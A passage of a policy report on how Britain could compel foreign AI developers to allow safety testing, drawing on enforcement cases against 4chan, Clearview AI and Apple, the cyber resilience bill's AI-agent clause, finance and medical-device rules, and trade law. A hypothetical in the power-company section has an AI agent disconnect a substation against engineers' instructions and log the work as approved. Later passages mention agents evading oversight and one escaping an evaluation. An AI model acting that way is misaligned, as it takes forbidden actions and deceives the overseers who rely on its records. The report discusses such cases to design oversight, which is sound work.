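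Payment of fines is a poor measure of compliance, though. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. It announced at the same time that the site had introduced the checks. Byrne wrote that Ofcom had sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four had refused, all of them his clients. That figure comes from an advocate and presumably doesn't treat leaving Britain as a refusal. Even so, it seems inconsistent with his claim that Ofcom has been defeated.

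The Act's supporters complain instead that enforcement has been slow and timid. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, replied that a law requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. A testing duty for a handful of developers should need far fewer documents, provided Parliament set the main terms in the legislation creating it.

### Clearview AI and data protection

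The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept from EU law after Brexit, applies to companies abroad if they handle personal data to offer goods or services to people in the UK, or if their handling of the data relates to monitoring how people there behave. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them to police forces and other government agencies. It had no British customers when the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, acted against it, so the Commissioner had to rely on the monitoring condition.

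In May 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice ordering it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already had. The notice was more intrusive than Ofcom's first demand to 4chan. Clearview argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

Unlike 4chan, Clearview fought in the British tribunals and won in 2023. The First-tier Tribunal agreed that the company's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. But Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and national security bodies, and the tribunal held that the regulation did not cover work for such clients, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained. The Commissioner therefore had no jurisdiction to issue the fine or the notice.

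The Commissioner appealed and won on three of four grounds in October 2025. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that monitoring doesn't require a human to watch anyone, and that the regulation can cover a company because its work is related to its customers' monitoring. It also held that working for foreign states doesn't exempt a private company from the regulation. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the tribunal sent the case to a new First-tier Tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal.

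Clearview then took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which listed a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reported Clearview's three grounds as being that it does not itself monitor behaviour, that its work is not related to its clients' monitoring in the required sense, and that work for foreign state clients is exempt. Rijo relied on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner, because Clearview's own argument was not among the published documents. Privacy International argues that the whole appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people.

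The American government has played little public part in the dispute. The case had lasted more than four years by the time of the hearing. If the Commissioner wins, the new tribunal still has to decide whether the fine was justified. If it upholds the fine, the Commissioner would then have to collect it from a company with no known assets in Britain.

Frontier AI developers also sell to the US government and its armed forces, so one might make an argument similar to Clearview's third ground, that Britain has no authority over a model adapted for the Pentagon. The Clearview rulings wouldn't settle this because they depend on the wording of data protection law, so an Act on testing should state whether it covers models supplied only to foreign governments.

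### Apple and the secret notice

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies to anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, and it defines such services broadly enough to include online storage and messaging. A minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the technical means to carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. Ministers can send a notice to a company abroad and require work abroad. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

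Everything known about the demand to Apple therefore comes from leaks or from statements by other people. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had given Apple a notice the month before, demanding access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. The reported target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer stores in Apple's iCloud, including phone backups, so that Apple cannot read it.

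Apple responded publicly on 21 February 2025. It stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and can hand over the contents under a warrant. The withdrawal therefore helped British investigators, but it did not let them open the protected backups of users in other countries.

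Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused, and confirmed that Apple had brought a claim about the power to issue technical capability notices. It did not confirm that the press reports were accurate.

President Trump compared the reported demand to something you hear about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told members of Congress that it would seriously violate Americans' privacy and ordered a legal review of whether it breached a data-access agreement between the two countries. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to American citizens' encrypted data.

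The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, covering only British users. Apple said at the time that it still could not offer the setting in Britain. If both press reports are right, American pressure protected Apple's customers outside Britain but left those in Britain in roughly the same position they had been in since February.

### What explains who complied?

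The three companies differed in several ways, as the table shows. Its last column describes a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have offices in London.

| | 4chan | Clearview AI | Apple | A large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in Britain | None | None known | Shops, offices and staff | Offices and research staff |
| British revenue | Probably small | None from British clients when fined | Large | Subscriptions and business contracts |
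| Burden of the demand | Two sets of information, later age checks | Deleting UK residents' data | Weaker encryption, according to press reports | Staff time, early access to a model, perhaps a later launch |
| Support from the US government | A regulator's warning, bills in Congress | Little in public | The president and the intelligence chief | Uncertain, possibly strong |
| Response | Ignored the fines and sued in America | Appealed in Britain | Withdrew the feature and went to a British tribunal | |

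Whether a company can ignore a British authority seems to depend largely on whether it has assets in Britain. Reddit, which has a London office, appealed against a data protection fine of £14.47 million, more than 26 times what Ofcom has demanded from 4chan. It later withdrew the appeal and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Meta has gone to court over Ofcom's method of basing fines on worldwide revenue (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). It would have less reason to do so if it expected never to pay.

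Clearview doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has spent years in British courts despite having no known British assets. It may have done so because the judges are interpreting EU data protection law as well as the British version, so a win in London could help it against European regulators.

Having assets in Britain doesn't ensure that a company will comply. Apple had far more to lose there than 4chan and still chose to withdraw a product feature. Companies with a real choice seem to weigh the value of the British market against the burden of the demand. The four fined sites that blocked British visitors presumably decided that those visitors weren't worth the trouble. Apple could give up one optional setting and keep nearly all of its British business, whereas complying would reportedly have meant weakening security for customers everywhere.

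The work involved in complying does little on its own to explain why companies refuse, since 4chan refused a request for only two sets of information. Large companies that object to the work have tended to say so in court. Meta, X and TikTok did this when Ofcom asked for data on how they moderate content, and they lost because they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A developer that objected to a month of testing as too expensive might well lose too.

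American political support apparently did more to change the British demand than to start the companies' resistance. 4chan had ignored Ofcom's requests for months before it went to court, and Apple withdrew its feature before Gabbard wrote to Congress. But three cases are too few to separate these influences properly, and a company that expects help may resist before anyone has offered it.

### How a frontier developer might respond

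A large frontier developer looks most like Apple, because its British offices and customers would make a fine hard to ignore. Orders to payment firms would also do more damage to a paid AI service than to an anonymous message board. But many British companies and public bodies now depend on these models daily, so a minister would hesitate to cut off their access, and the developer would know this.

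A developer that disliked a British test could also do as Apple did, withholding only its newest model and continuing to sell its older ones in Britain. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Britain only at the end of February 2025, so AI companies can tolerate a delay of some weeks.

When a pornography site blocks British visitors, children in Britain are less likely to see it, so the Act achieves part of its purpose. But if a developer keeps a frontier model out of Britain, the model can still help someone in another country break into a British hospital's computers. AISI would lose its early access to the model, and Britain would still face much of the risk.

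Whether developers would accept testing or withdraw from Britain depends heavily on which duty Parliament imposes. Few would leave over a duty to notify. A duty to provide access for 30 days would be more demanding, but the testers would work on a temporary version, without weakening the product that customers use. Judging by these cases, a company with a substantial British business would probably accept that duty, perhaps after a lawsuit. A duty to wait for clearance is much closer to what Apple faced, because the company would lose control over its own product, and it would be more tempted to withdraw.

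## Can Britain reach AI developers as suppliers to essential services?

Britain could also start with the developer's customers. Inspectors can enter a British hospital, power company or bank, regulators can fine it, and it can't leave the country to avoid a new rule. If the law makes these organisations responsible for the AI they use, they have to get the necessary information and access from their suppliers by contract. The law can also let a regulator put duties directly on a supplier because an essential service depends on it.

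Britain already regulates cyber security partly through essential services. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 require operators of services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend those regulations. In October 2026 ministers proposed adding a clause on AI agents to the bill. With no frontier AI bill expected soon, the clause is the closest the government has come to a legal power to test AI. Banks are outside the NIS system because financial regulators supervise them under separate law.

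### How the bill treats suppliers

The bill adds several kinds of business to the NIS system. In a Lords debate in July 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the government listed data centres, companies that manage large electricity flows to smart appliances, and larger providers of outsourced IT services, but not AI developers. The listed businesses are covered if they provide the relevant service in the UK, wherever they are established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

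A regulator could still designate an AI developer as a "critical supplier" under clause 12. Regulators make these designations company by company. The company must supply goods or services directly to an essential service and rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be able to disrupt the essential service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

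The requirement of direct supply matters for AI because many organisations get their models through a cloud provider or a software company. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, that would have covered supply "directly or through one or more intermediaries", so that regulators could deal with dependencies beyond the immediate contract.

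Ministers would also gain powers to make further regulations, described in the UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025). They intend to use these powers to specify what operators must do about risks from suppliers, such as setting contractual requirements, carrying out security checks and making continuity plans. Such a regulation could forbid a power company to let an AI agent operate its network unless the supplier had agreed to testing. British officials would not need to send the developer anything, because the condition would be in its customer's contract. The developer would then decide whether the sale was worth agreeing to the testing.

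The same powers allow ministers to bring new types of service into the system if those services have become essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. If enough of Britain came to depend on three or four models, ministers could argue that supplying those models was an essential service. That would be a much bigger step than designating one supplier, and ministers haven't proposed it.

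### The clause on AI agents

Early in the bill's passage, in February 2026, the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In October, after the summer's incidents, the minister told Parliament that he was considering how near misses could be reported and how the bill could better protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

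Ministers tabled their clause a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It went before the Lords at report stage on 26 October. A loss of oversight or control of an AI agent triggers the clause. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) earlier described loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

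This trigger covers only part of what AISI looks for. It would not apply if a criminal used a model to break into a water company and the model did as it was told, because nobody would have lost control of an agent. A pre-deployment evaluation would normally test for that kind of misuse.

The clause leaves its main definitions to regulations, so Parliament has not settled what counts as an agent or how much control somebody must lose. If an agent ignores an instruction and an engineer shuts it down ten seconds later, the regulations could treat that as a loss of control, a near miss or an ordinary software fault. The number of reports and inspections would depend heavily on the definition.

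Regulations under the clause could provide for inspections, tests and fines. As introduced, the bill set a general maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Of the four testing duties, the clause could support the duties to give access and to run prescribed tests, but it doesn't create a duty to wait for clearance.

Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and both Houses must approve them. Parliament's approval is a limited check, because it can't amend regulations of this kind and hardly ever rejects them. Some peers were already uneasy about smaller powers in the bill. UK Parliament's amendment papers include a proposal to stop ministers from using regulations to change what official reports on the NIS rules must cover. A Lords committee had objected to that power.

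The same papers refer to a proposed clause that would have covered standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI. But AISI may not need its own powers to take part in inspections, because the existing rules, reproduced in Prighter's *Power of inspection*, let a regulator appoint somebody else to carry out all or part of an inspection. The energy regulator, Ofgem, could presumably appoint AISI's testers, which would be quicker than hiring its own.

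The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November 2026. The two Houses have to agree on a single text before the bill can become law. Even then, no company would have to test anything until ministers had consulted and Parliament had approved the regulations.

### Does the clause reach AI companies anywhere in the world?

Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the news site UnHerd, argued that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". On her reading, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their systems and make them run tests. She also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. The government's factsheet describes its "agentic AI resilience measures" much more narrowly. It says they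 are for regulated operators and are not a general regime for AI.

Whether the clause covers an AI developer depends mostly on whether the developer is a "regulated person" under the bill. A company becomes one by running a listed service or by being designated. Training a powerful model and selling it widely in Britain isn't enough, so OpenAI could have more British users than any power company has customers and still have no duties under the clause. The bill is therefore not a general AI regime, as stated in the factsheet.

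But the bill's regulation-making powers extend to suppliers as well as regulated operators. The government says they include setting particular duties for designated critical suppliers. If a regulator designated a developer in San Francisco, those duties would probably apply despite its location. As in the dispute with BMW and Volkswagen, the power would fail to achieve its purpose if the most important suppliers could escape it by being abroad, and the sanctions are civil, since the government says these regulations could not create criminal offences.

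Smith's argument depends on designation. The article's example is an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model or builds on an open-weight one, which could make the developer a critical supplier. That is plausible if the developer sells the model to the energy company. It is much less plausible for open weights, because a developer that published the weights online and has no contract with the energy company can hardly be said to supply it directly.

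So the clause could reach foreign AI companies, but only one at a time and because they supply particular British customers. Smith's argument about scrutiny is stronger, because ministers could change how much the clause demands by rewriting definitions that Parliament cannot amend.

### An American model in a British power company

Take a company that distributes electricity to two million homes in the north of England. It uses an agent, built on an American developer's model, to plan repairs and reroute power around faults. As an operator of essential services, the company already has duties to Ofgem under the NIS Regulations.

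One night the agent disconnects a substation that engineers had told it to leave alone, and it records the work as approved. The engineers restore power within an hour. If regulations made under the clause covered this, the power company would have to report it, and Ofgem could send inspectors, who could read the agent's logs, interview the engineers and run the agent on a copy of the company's systems to see whether it repeated the behaviour. All of this could happen in Britain with the company's cooperation, and it could be fined for refusing.

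Ofgem would learn a good deal about the agent but less about the model, because the power company has only a customer's access to the model. The company can't switch off the model's trained-in safeguards and doesn't know how the developer trained it. If the fault lay in the model rather than in the instructions or software the company had added, Ofgem would need the developer's help.

The power company's contract might require the developer to assist. If not, Ofgem could consider designating the developer as a critical supplier, but this would raise two difficulties. First, the developer would have to supply the company directly. If the company rented the model from Microsoft or Amazon, the cloud provider would be the direct supplier instead. Second, Ofgem would have to show that the essential service depended on the model. An agent that reroutes power might qualify, but one that drafts letters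 to customers would not. The developer would also point out that the company could switch to a rival's model or go back to using engineers.

If Ofgem did designate the developer and it refused to cooperate, a fine would be as hard to collect in America as one of Ofcom's. But Ofgem could also act against the power company, which has strong reasons to obey. Ofcom had no such option with 4chan. Ministers were already seeking a related power for national security cases. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reported plans under which providers of essential services could be ordered to stop using a risky company's technology. The plans targeted suppliers linked to hostile states, and using them against an American company for refusing a test would be a serious diplomatic step.

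An order to stop using the model would also hurt the power company, perhaps more than the developer, because a few British utilities provide only a small part of a frontier developer's revenue. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. A developer that disliked the new duties could use its terms of use to bar essential services from using its model. The power company would then have to use an older or weaker model, including for its own cyber defence.

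### The stronger version for banks

Britain already has a way to regulate suppliers to the financial sector directly. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a "critical third party", a company whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Parliament was thinking mainly of cloud computing, where many banks depend on the same few American companies. The Treasury can designate an overseas supplier without the company having to set up a British subsidiary.

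The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated company must map the resources its important services depend on, test whether those services would survive severe disruption, report major incidents and regularly assess its own compliance for the regulators. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can demand information, order an independent review and direct the company to act. Their strongest sanction is to restrict or prohibit the company's services to financial firms, which works in Britain even if the company keeps its money abroad.

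When deciding whether to designate a supplier, the Treasury considers how many firms use it and how important its services are to them. This test suits AI better than the bill's does. A model could matter if forty banks used it to approve payments, even if losing it for a day wouldn't disrupt any one of them.

But the Treasury has been slow to use the power. When the Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services in January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any AI or cloud provider. The committee urged it to designate the critical ones by the end of the year. Designation takes a long time because the Treasury must consult the regulators and give the company time to object. Officials may also hesitate to single out an American company that is important to the whole banking system.

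The tests would also differ from AISI's. Financial regulators want to know whether payments would continue if a data centre flooded or a supplier suffered a cyber attack, so a model could pass their tests and still be able to help someone attack a bank.

### Tests before release, or only after an incident?

The AI clause is best suited to testing after an incident. According to Telecompaper, its purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. If regulations also covered near misses, inspectors could arrive before anyone was hurt, but only after an AI agent had misbehaved.

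Regulations could probably also require some earlier testing. The bill's wider powers cover identifying and reducing risks to essential services, so ministers could tell a power company to test an agent before connecting it to the grid. MLex also mentioned a proposal in August that regulated AI services should have to prove they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. Proving this would require testing the model.

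These tests would happen before an essential service used the model, but not necessarily before the public could. An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer isn't supplying it to anybody. The most ambitious use of the bill would be to designate a developer because a power company already uses one of its models, then require tests before the developer replaced that model with a new version. Even that wouldn't delay the new version's general launch, because the developer could keep the power company on the old one for another month and release the new one to everybody else.

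Accidents inside a developer's own laboratory are even harder to regulate this way. If an agent escaped from an internal evaluation in California and attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, and inspectors could examine the hospital's systems. But the clause would not let inspectors examine the model, because the developer would not be the hospital's supplier.

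## Could testing be made a condition of selling AI in Britain?

Companies must show that a new medicine, car or heart monitor meets British requirements before they can sell it in Britain. Parliament could treat frontier models the same way, through what trade lawyers call a market-access condition.

The illustrative access clause given earlier would fine a developer that launched in Britain without giving AISI 30 days' access, but selling the model would remain lawful. A market-access condition would make it unlawful for anyone to supply the model until the developer had met the condition. A regulator would not need to collect a fine in California, because it could forbid British resellers, app stores and public bodies to deal in the model.

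The developer could also refuse the test by not selling the model in Britain, whereas a company ordered to hand over documents cannot lawfully refuse. As with the earlier clause, the rule would not cover a model that the developer never supplied in Britain.

### How Britain does it for medical devices

Under *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, only a person established in Great Britain may place a medical device on the market. A foreign manufacturer, such as an Ohio company selling insulin pumps to British hospitals, must appoint a "UK responsible person" with written authority to act for it. The appointment must be a legal contract that lists the required tasks, according to the NHS Innovation Service's *Registering your medical device with MHRA*.

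The responsible person registers the pump with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before the first sale. They check that the manufacturer has prepared its technical documents and gone through any required assessment, and they keep copies for inspection. If the MHRA asks for a sample, the responsible person must hand one over if they have it. Otherwise they pass the request to the manufacturer in Ohio and tell the MHRA whether it intends to comply. If the manufacturer breaks the rules, the responsible person must end the contract and inform the MHRA. The manufacturer then has to find another responsible person before it can sell again.

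The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the device's risk. The MHRA's guidance, *Regulating medical devices in the UK*, lets manufacturers of the simplest devices declare for themselves that they comply, while riskier devices need an assessment by an independent body. The MHRA can therefore supervise a very large market without testing most of the products.

A representative in London would rarely control an unreleased model, so under the device rules they could answer a request for access by reporting that the developer had declined. An AI law would therefore have to keep a model off the market if its developer refused access.

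### What would trigger the condition, and who would answer for it?

Parliament would first have to decide what would make a model subject to the testing rule. One option is offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model.

| Trigger | Whom Britain could act against | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selling subscriptions to British users | The developer's British company, payment firms | Free versions |
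| Offering API access | Cloud companies, British firms that build on the model | Access bought by an overseas branch |
| Listing in an app store | Apple and Google | Use through a web browser |
| Public procurement | The public body that is buying | All private customers |

A rule that covered only sales would encourage developers to give the newest model away for a few months. Medical device law deals with this by requiring registration from anyone who "sells, leases, lends or gifts" a device, as *Register medical devices to place on the market* explains. An AI law could likewise cover any supply to British users, paid or free, and be enforced through app-store listings.

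Procurement is the easiest place to start. Ministers could probably write a testing condition into government contracts without a new Act, and a developer that refused would lose only its public customers. But a model the government didn't buy would not have to be tested, however many people in Britain used it.

The developer would then appoint a representative with a British address and enough assets to pay a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic could use their London companies. The developer's contract with the representative should oblige it to supply whatever AISI may lawfully ask for, because a representative who can only pass on requests adds little.

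The evidence required would depend on which testing duty Parliament chose. A registration form would be enough for a duty to notify. For a duty to give access, AISI would certify that it had used the model for 30 days on the agreed terms, whatever it found. A duty to run prescribed tests would require a file of results and a signed statement of which version the developer tested. Under a duty to wait for clearance, AISI would have to be satisfied with the results.

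The first three need a deadline that binds AISI as well. Otherwise, if developers had to wait for an understaffed AISI, an access condition would unintentionally become a clearance condition. The workload looks manageable. If six developers each released a qualifying model every two months, AISI would run 36 tests a year, about three at any time.

If a developer did not meet the condition, Britain could keep out the new model and leave older, registered ones on sale. Keeping a model out is much easier than withdrawing it later, when hospitals and banks have built it into their systems. A developer that submitted false results should face a heavier penalty, perhaps including suspension of its other models, because AISI could no longer trust its other submissions.

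### Four hard cases

If a developer used a new model inside its American offices for four months before selling it, the condition would give AISI access only in the last month. If the developer never sold the model, AISI would get no access at all. Parliament could enforce a duty to report internal models by making the right to sell any model in Britain depend on it. That would put the developer's whole British business at risk, but a minister would have to be willing to remove products that millions of people use because of a dispute over a model they have never seen.

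Open-weight models pose a different problem, because a developer can't withhold a model from Britain once it has published the weights. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, but a European who found a copy could still run it. The condition could instead apply to British businesses that host an open model for customers or sell products built on it, much as device law regulates importers. AISI could download and test the model without the developer's help, but only after its public release.

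British customers can also get a model through an American cloud company. That would count as supply in Britain, as under the earlier clause, and large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have British businesses to protect. A testing condition would be harder to apply if a London bank's New York office bought access and let London staff use it. Individuals could also get access through a virtual private network.

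The law could require developers to take reasonable steps to keep untested models from British users, such as checking billing addresses, and accept that some people would get through. The restriction doesn't have to stop everyone, because its aim is to persuade the developer to submit the model for testing. Large companies getting around it would matter more. If British banks could all buy access through New York, the developer would lose little by staying out of the British market, so Britain would have little to bargain with.

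The last difficulty is that developers often change a model without changing its name. If every change needed a new 30-day test, British users would get all updates, including security fixes, a month late. If only a new name triggered a test, developers would keep old names to avoid testing. A workable rule might require a fresh test when the developer has trained a new underlying model, or when the model's scores have risen by more than a set margin in the developer's own runs of tests chosen by AISI. Developers would only have to give notice of other changes, as with changes to a device's registered details.

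### How much is the British market worth to developers?

Making testing a condition of sale would work only if companies want to sell in Britain. The best measure of that would be Britain's share of users and revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business, but those figures are hard to find, and the available substitutes are imprecise.

Britain bought $110.8 billion of American services in 2025, more than any other country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). Financial and business services were among the largest categories, so the total shows the importance of the British market in general. The digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, is a closer guide to what big technology companies earn there. It raises around £800 million a year, according to ITPro's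 *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, which implies taxable revenue of about £40 billion. Google therefore has a good deal of revenue to lose in Britain, but most of it comes from advertising, which a condition on AI models wouldn't affect.

Britain produces a little over 3% of the world's output and probably accounts for a somewhat larger share of spending on AI, because it is rich and English-speaking. A hypothetical developer with $50 billion of annual revenue, 4% of it British, would lose $2 billion a year by leaving Britain. Waiting a month to launch a new model there would cost far less, because most customers would keep paying for the old one. If a tenth of British spending depended on having the newest model at once, the developer would lose about $17 million, so it would accept the test if it considered only British revenue.

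Britain depends heavily on these companies. Smith noted that it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own (Google DeepMind is American-owned) and relies on American and Chinese models. As an example, she cited a serious flaw that researchers using OpenAI's tools found in October in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If attackers abroad have the newest model and British defenders don't, a delay harms Britain's security as well as its economy.

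Investment gives the companies further influence. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside a technology agreement between the British and American governments, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Companies can cancel data centres they have promised but not built, though they can't easily move existing ones.

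The British government has also been anxious not to provoke Washington. Its diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August, the government signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax after Trump's tariff threat (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026).

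Britain therefore seems able to insist on a modest condition, such as a month's access for testing on predictable terms. A threat to keep the best models out for a year would be much harder to believe, because Britain would suffer more than the developer.

### What do past delays show?

Smith's figure for delayed and withheld releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares the American release of each with its release in Britain and the EU. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in Britain and 26% in the EU.

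Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could still use the model through its API. Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market.

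The evidence about causes is weaker, because a company lobbying against a privacy law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and outsiders can't see the company's internal discussions. The researchers used public sources to look for the most likely reason in each of 68 cases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Most of these involved data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. In nine cases the main reason seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

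Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies were reacting to uncertainty as much as to the rules themselves, and a fixed 30-day test might deter them less than a vague duty with no end date. But the EU also differs from Britain in its other laws and its 24 official languages, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

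The study also cannot predict the effect of a testing duty, because Britain had none. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed releases, but cautioned that it might do so later. The study's figures do offer a baseline. If Britain made testing a condition of sale and its share of delayed releases rose well above 7% while the EU's stayed level, the condition would be the likely cause.

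### What do world trade rules allow?

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements limit the conditions that Britain can put on imports. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers services. A model that people use over the internet looks more like a service, though lawyers dispute how far either agreement covers AI. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers requirements for goods, so it might apply to a robot with a model inside it.

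As a basic rule, Britain may not treat American suppliers worse than those of other countries, or worse than its own suppliers where it has promised not to. A testing condition that named American companies would invite a challenge. A condition that applied to every model above a capability threshold would be less open to challenge, even if nearly all those models were American, provided officials could justify the threshold on safety grounds and hadn't set it just above the level of a British company's best model.

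Even if a condition restricts trade, a government can defend it as necessary to protect life, health or public order. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists the four things that WTO panels consider: how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

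Britain would do well on the first. On the second, Washington could argue that keeping a model out of Britain doesn't stop criminals elsewhere from using it against British targets. Requiring a month's access restricts trade much less than requiring developers to wait for clearance. The argument would probably centre on alternatives, above all the present voluntary system. Britain could reply that voluntary access stopped for 17 days in September.

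Trager and colleagues concluded that AI trade controls based on internationally agreed standards would probably pass this test, but Britain couldn't rely on that conclusion if it acted alone. It could instead invoke the agreements' exceptions for essential security interests, which give governments wide discretion. In practice, Washington's quicker ways of objecting are a greater danger than a WTO case. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments.

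### Do source-code clauses protect American developers?

Some of Britain's newer trade agreements contain a more specific limit. The governments promise not to require "the transfer of, or access to, source code of software" as a condition of its import, distribution, sale or use. Source code is the instructions that programmers write. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) identifies such clauses in Britain's agreements with the EU, Australia, Singapore and Ukraine, and in the trans-Pacific agreement, the CPTPP.

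No such clause binds Britain towards the United States. The two countries have no free trade agreement. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) state that they are not legally binding, and they include no promise about source code. Both governments agreed only to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions".

Those negotiations could change the position. Project DISCO, a technology policy site run by an American industry group, has called for a deal that protects source code and pointed to Britain's agreement with Ukraine as a model. American policy on this has gone back and forth. The first Trump administration included source-code protection in its agreement with Canada and Mexico, but the Biden administration withdrew support for such clauses in 2023 to leave more room for regulating AI.

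The Ukraine agreement would allow some testing. It lets a "regulatory body", a court or a "designated conformity assessment body" demand source code for an investigation, inspection or examination. AISI is currently none of these, so Britain would have to give it formal status before relying on the exception. Jones and colleagues warn that the agreement doesn't define a conformity assessment body, leaving the position of private auditors unclear. The CPTPP is stricter. Its exception lets a government require a company to modify source code to comply with the law, but doesn't provide for access to it.

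Most tests of a frontier model involve sending it requests and studying what it does, not reading its source code. But the treaties don't define "source code", and Jones and colleagues think a court could reasonably read the term to include APIs, which would put even this basic testing in doubt. If Britain signs a digital agreement with the United States, its negotiators should explicitly exclude API access and model evaluations from the source code clause. Such clauses usually don't cover government purchasing, which is another advantage of starting there.

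Britain's existing treaties protect the French developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, against British demands for its source code, subject to exceptions. Mistral couldn't normally enforce this protection itself, however, because the promises are between governments.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed using market access on a much larger scale, through an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. To qualify, a country would have to write minimum safety standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Its own regulator would license developers, large data centres and the most capable models. Countries in the scheme would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods whose supply chains had used uncertified AI. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.

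The proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for national authorities, which license pilots and aircraft. China, for example, recognises foreign certificates if the issuing country applies at least the organisation's minimum standards. An advantage of doing the same for AI is that American officials would inspect American companies, so no foreign inspector would need to see their secrets.

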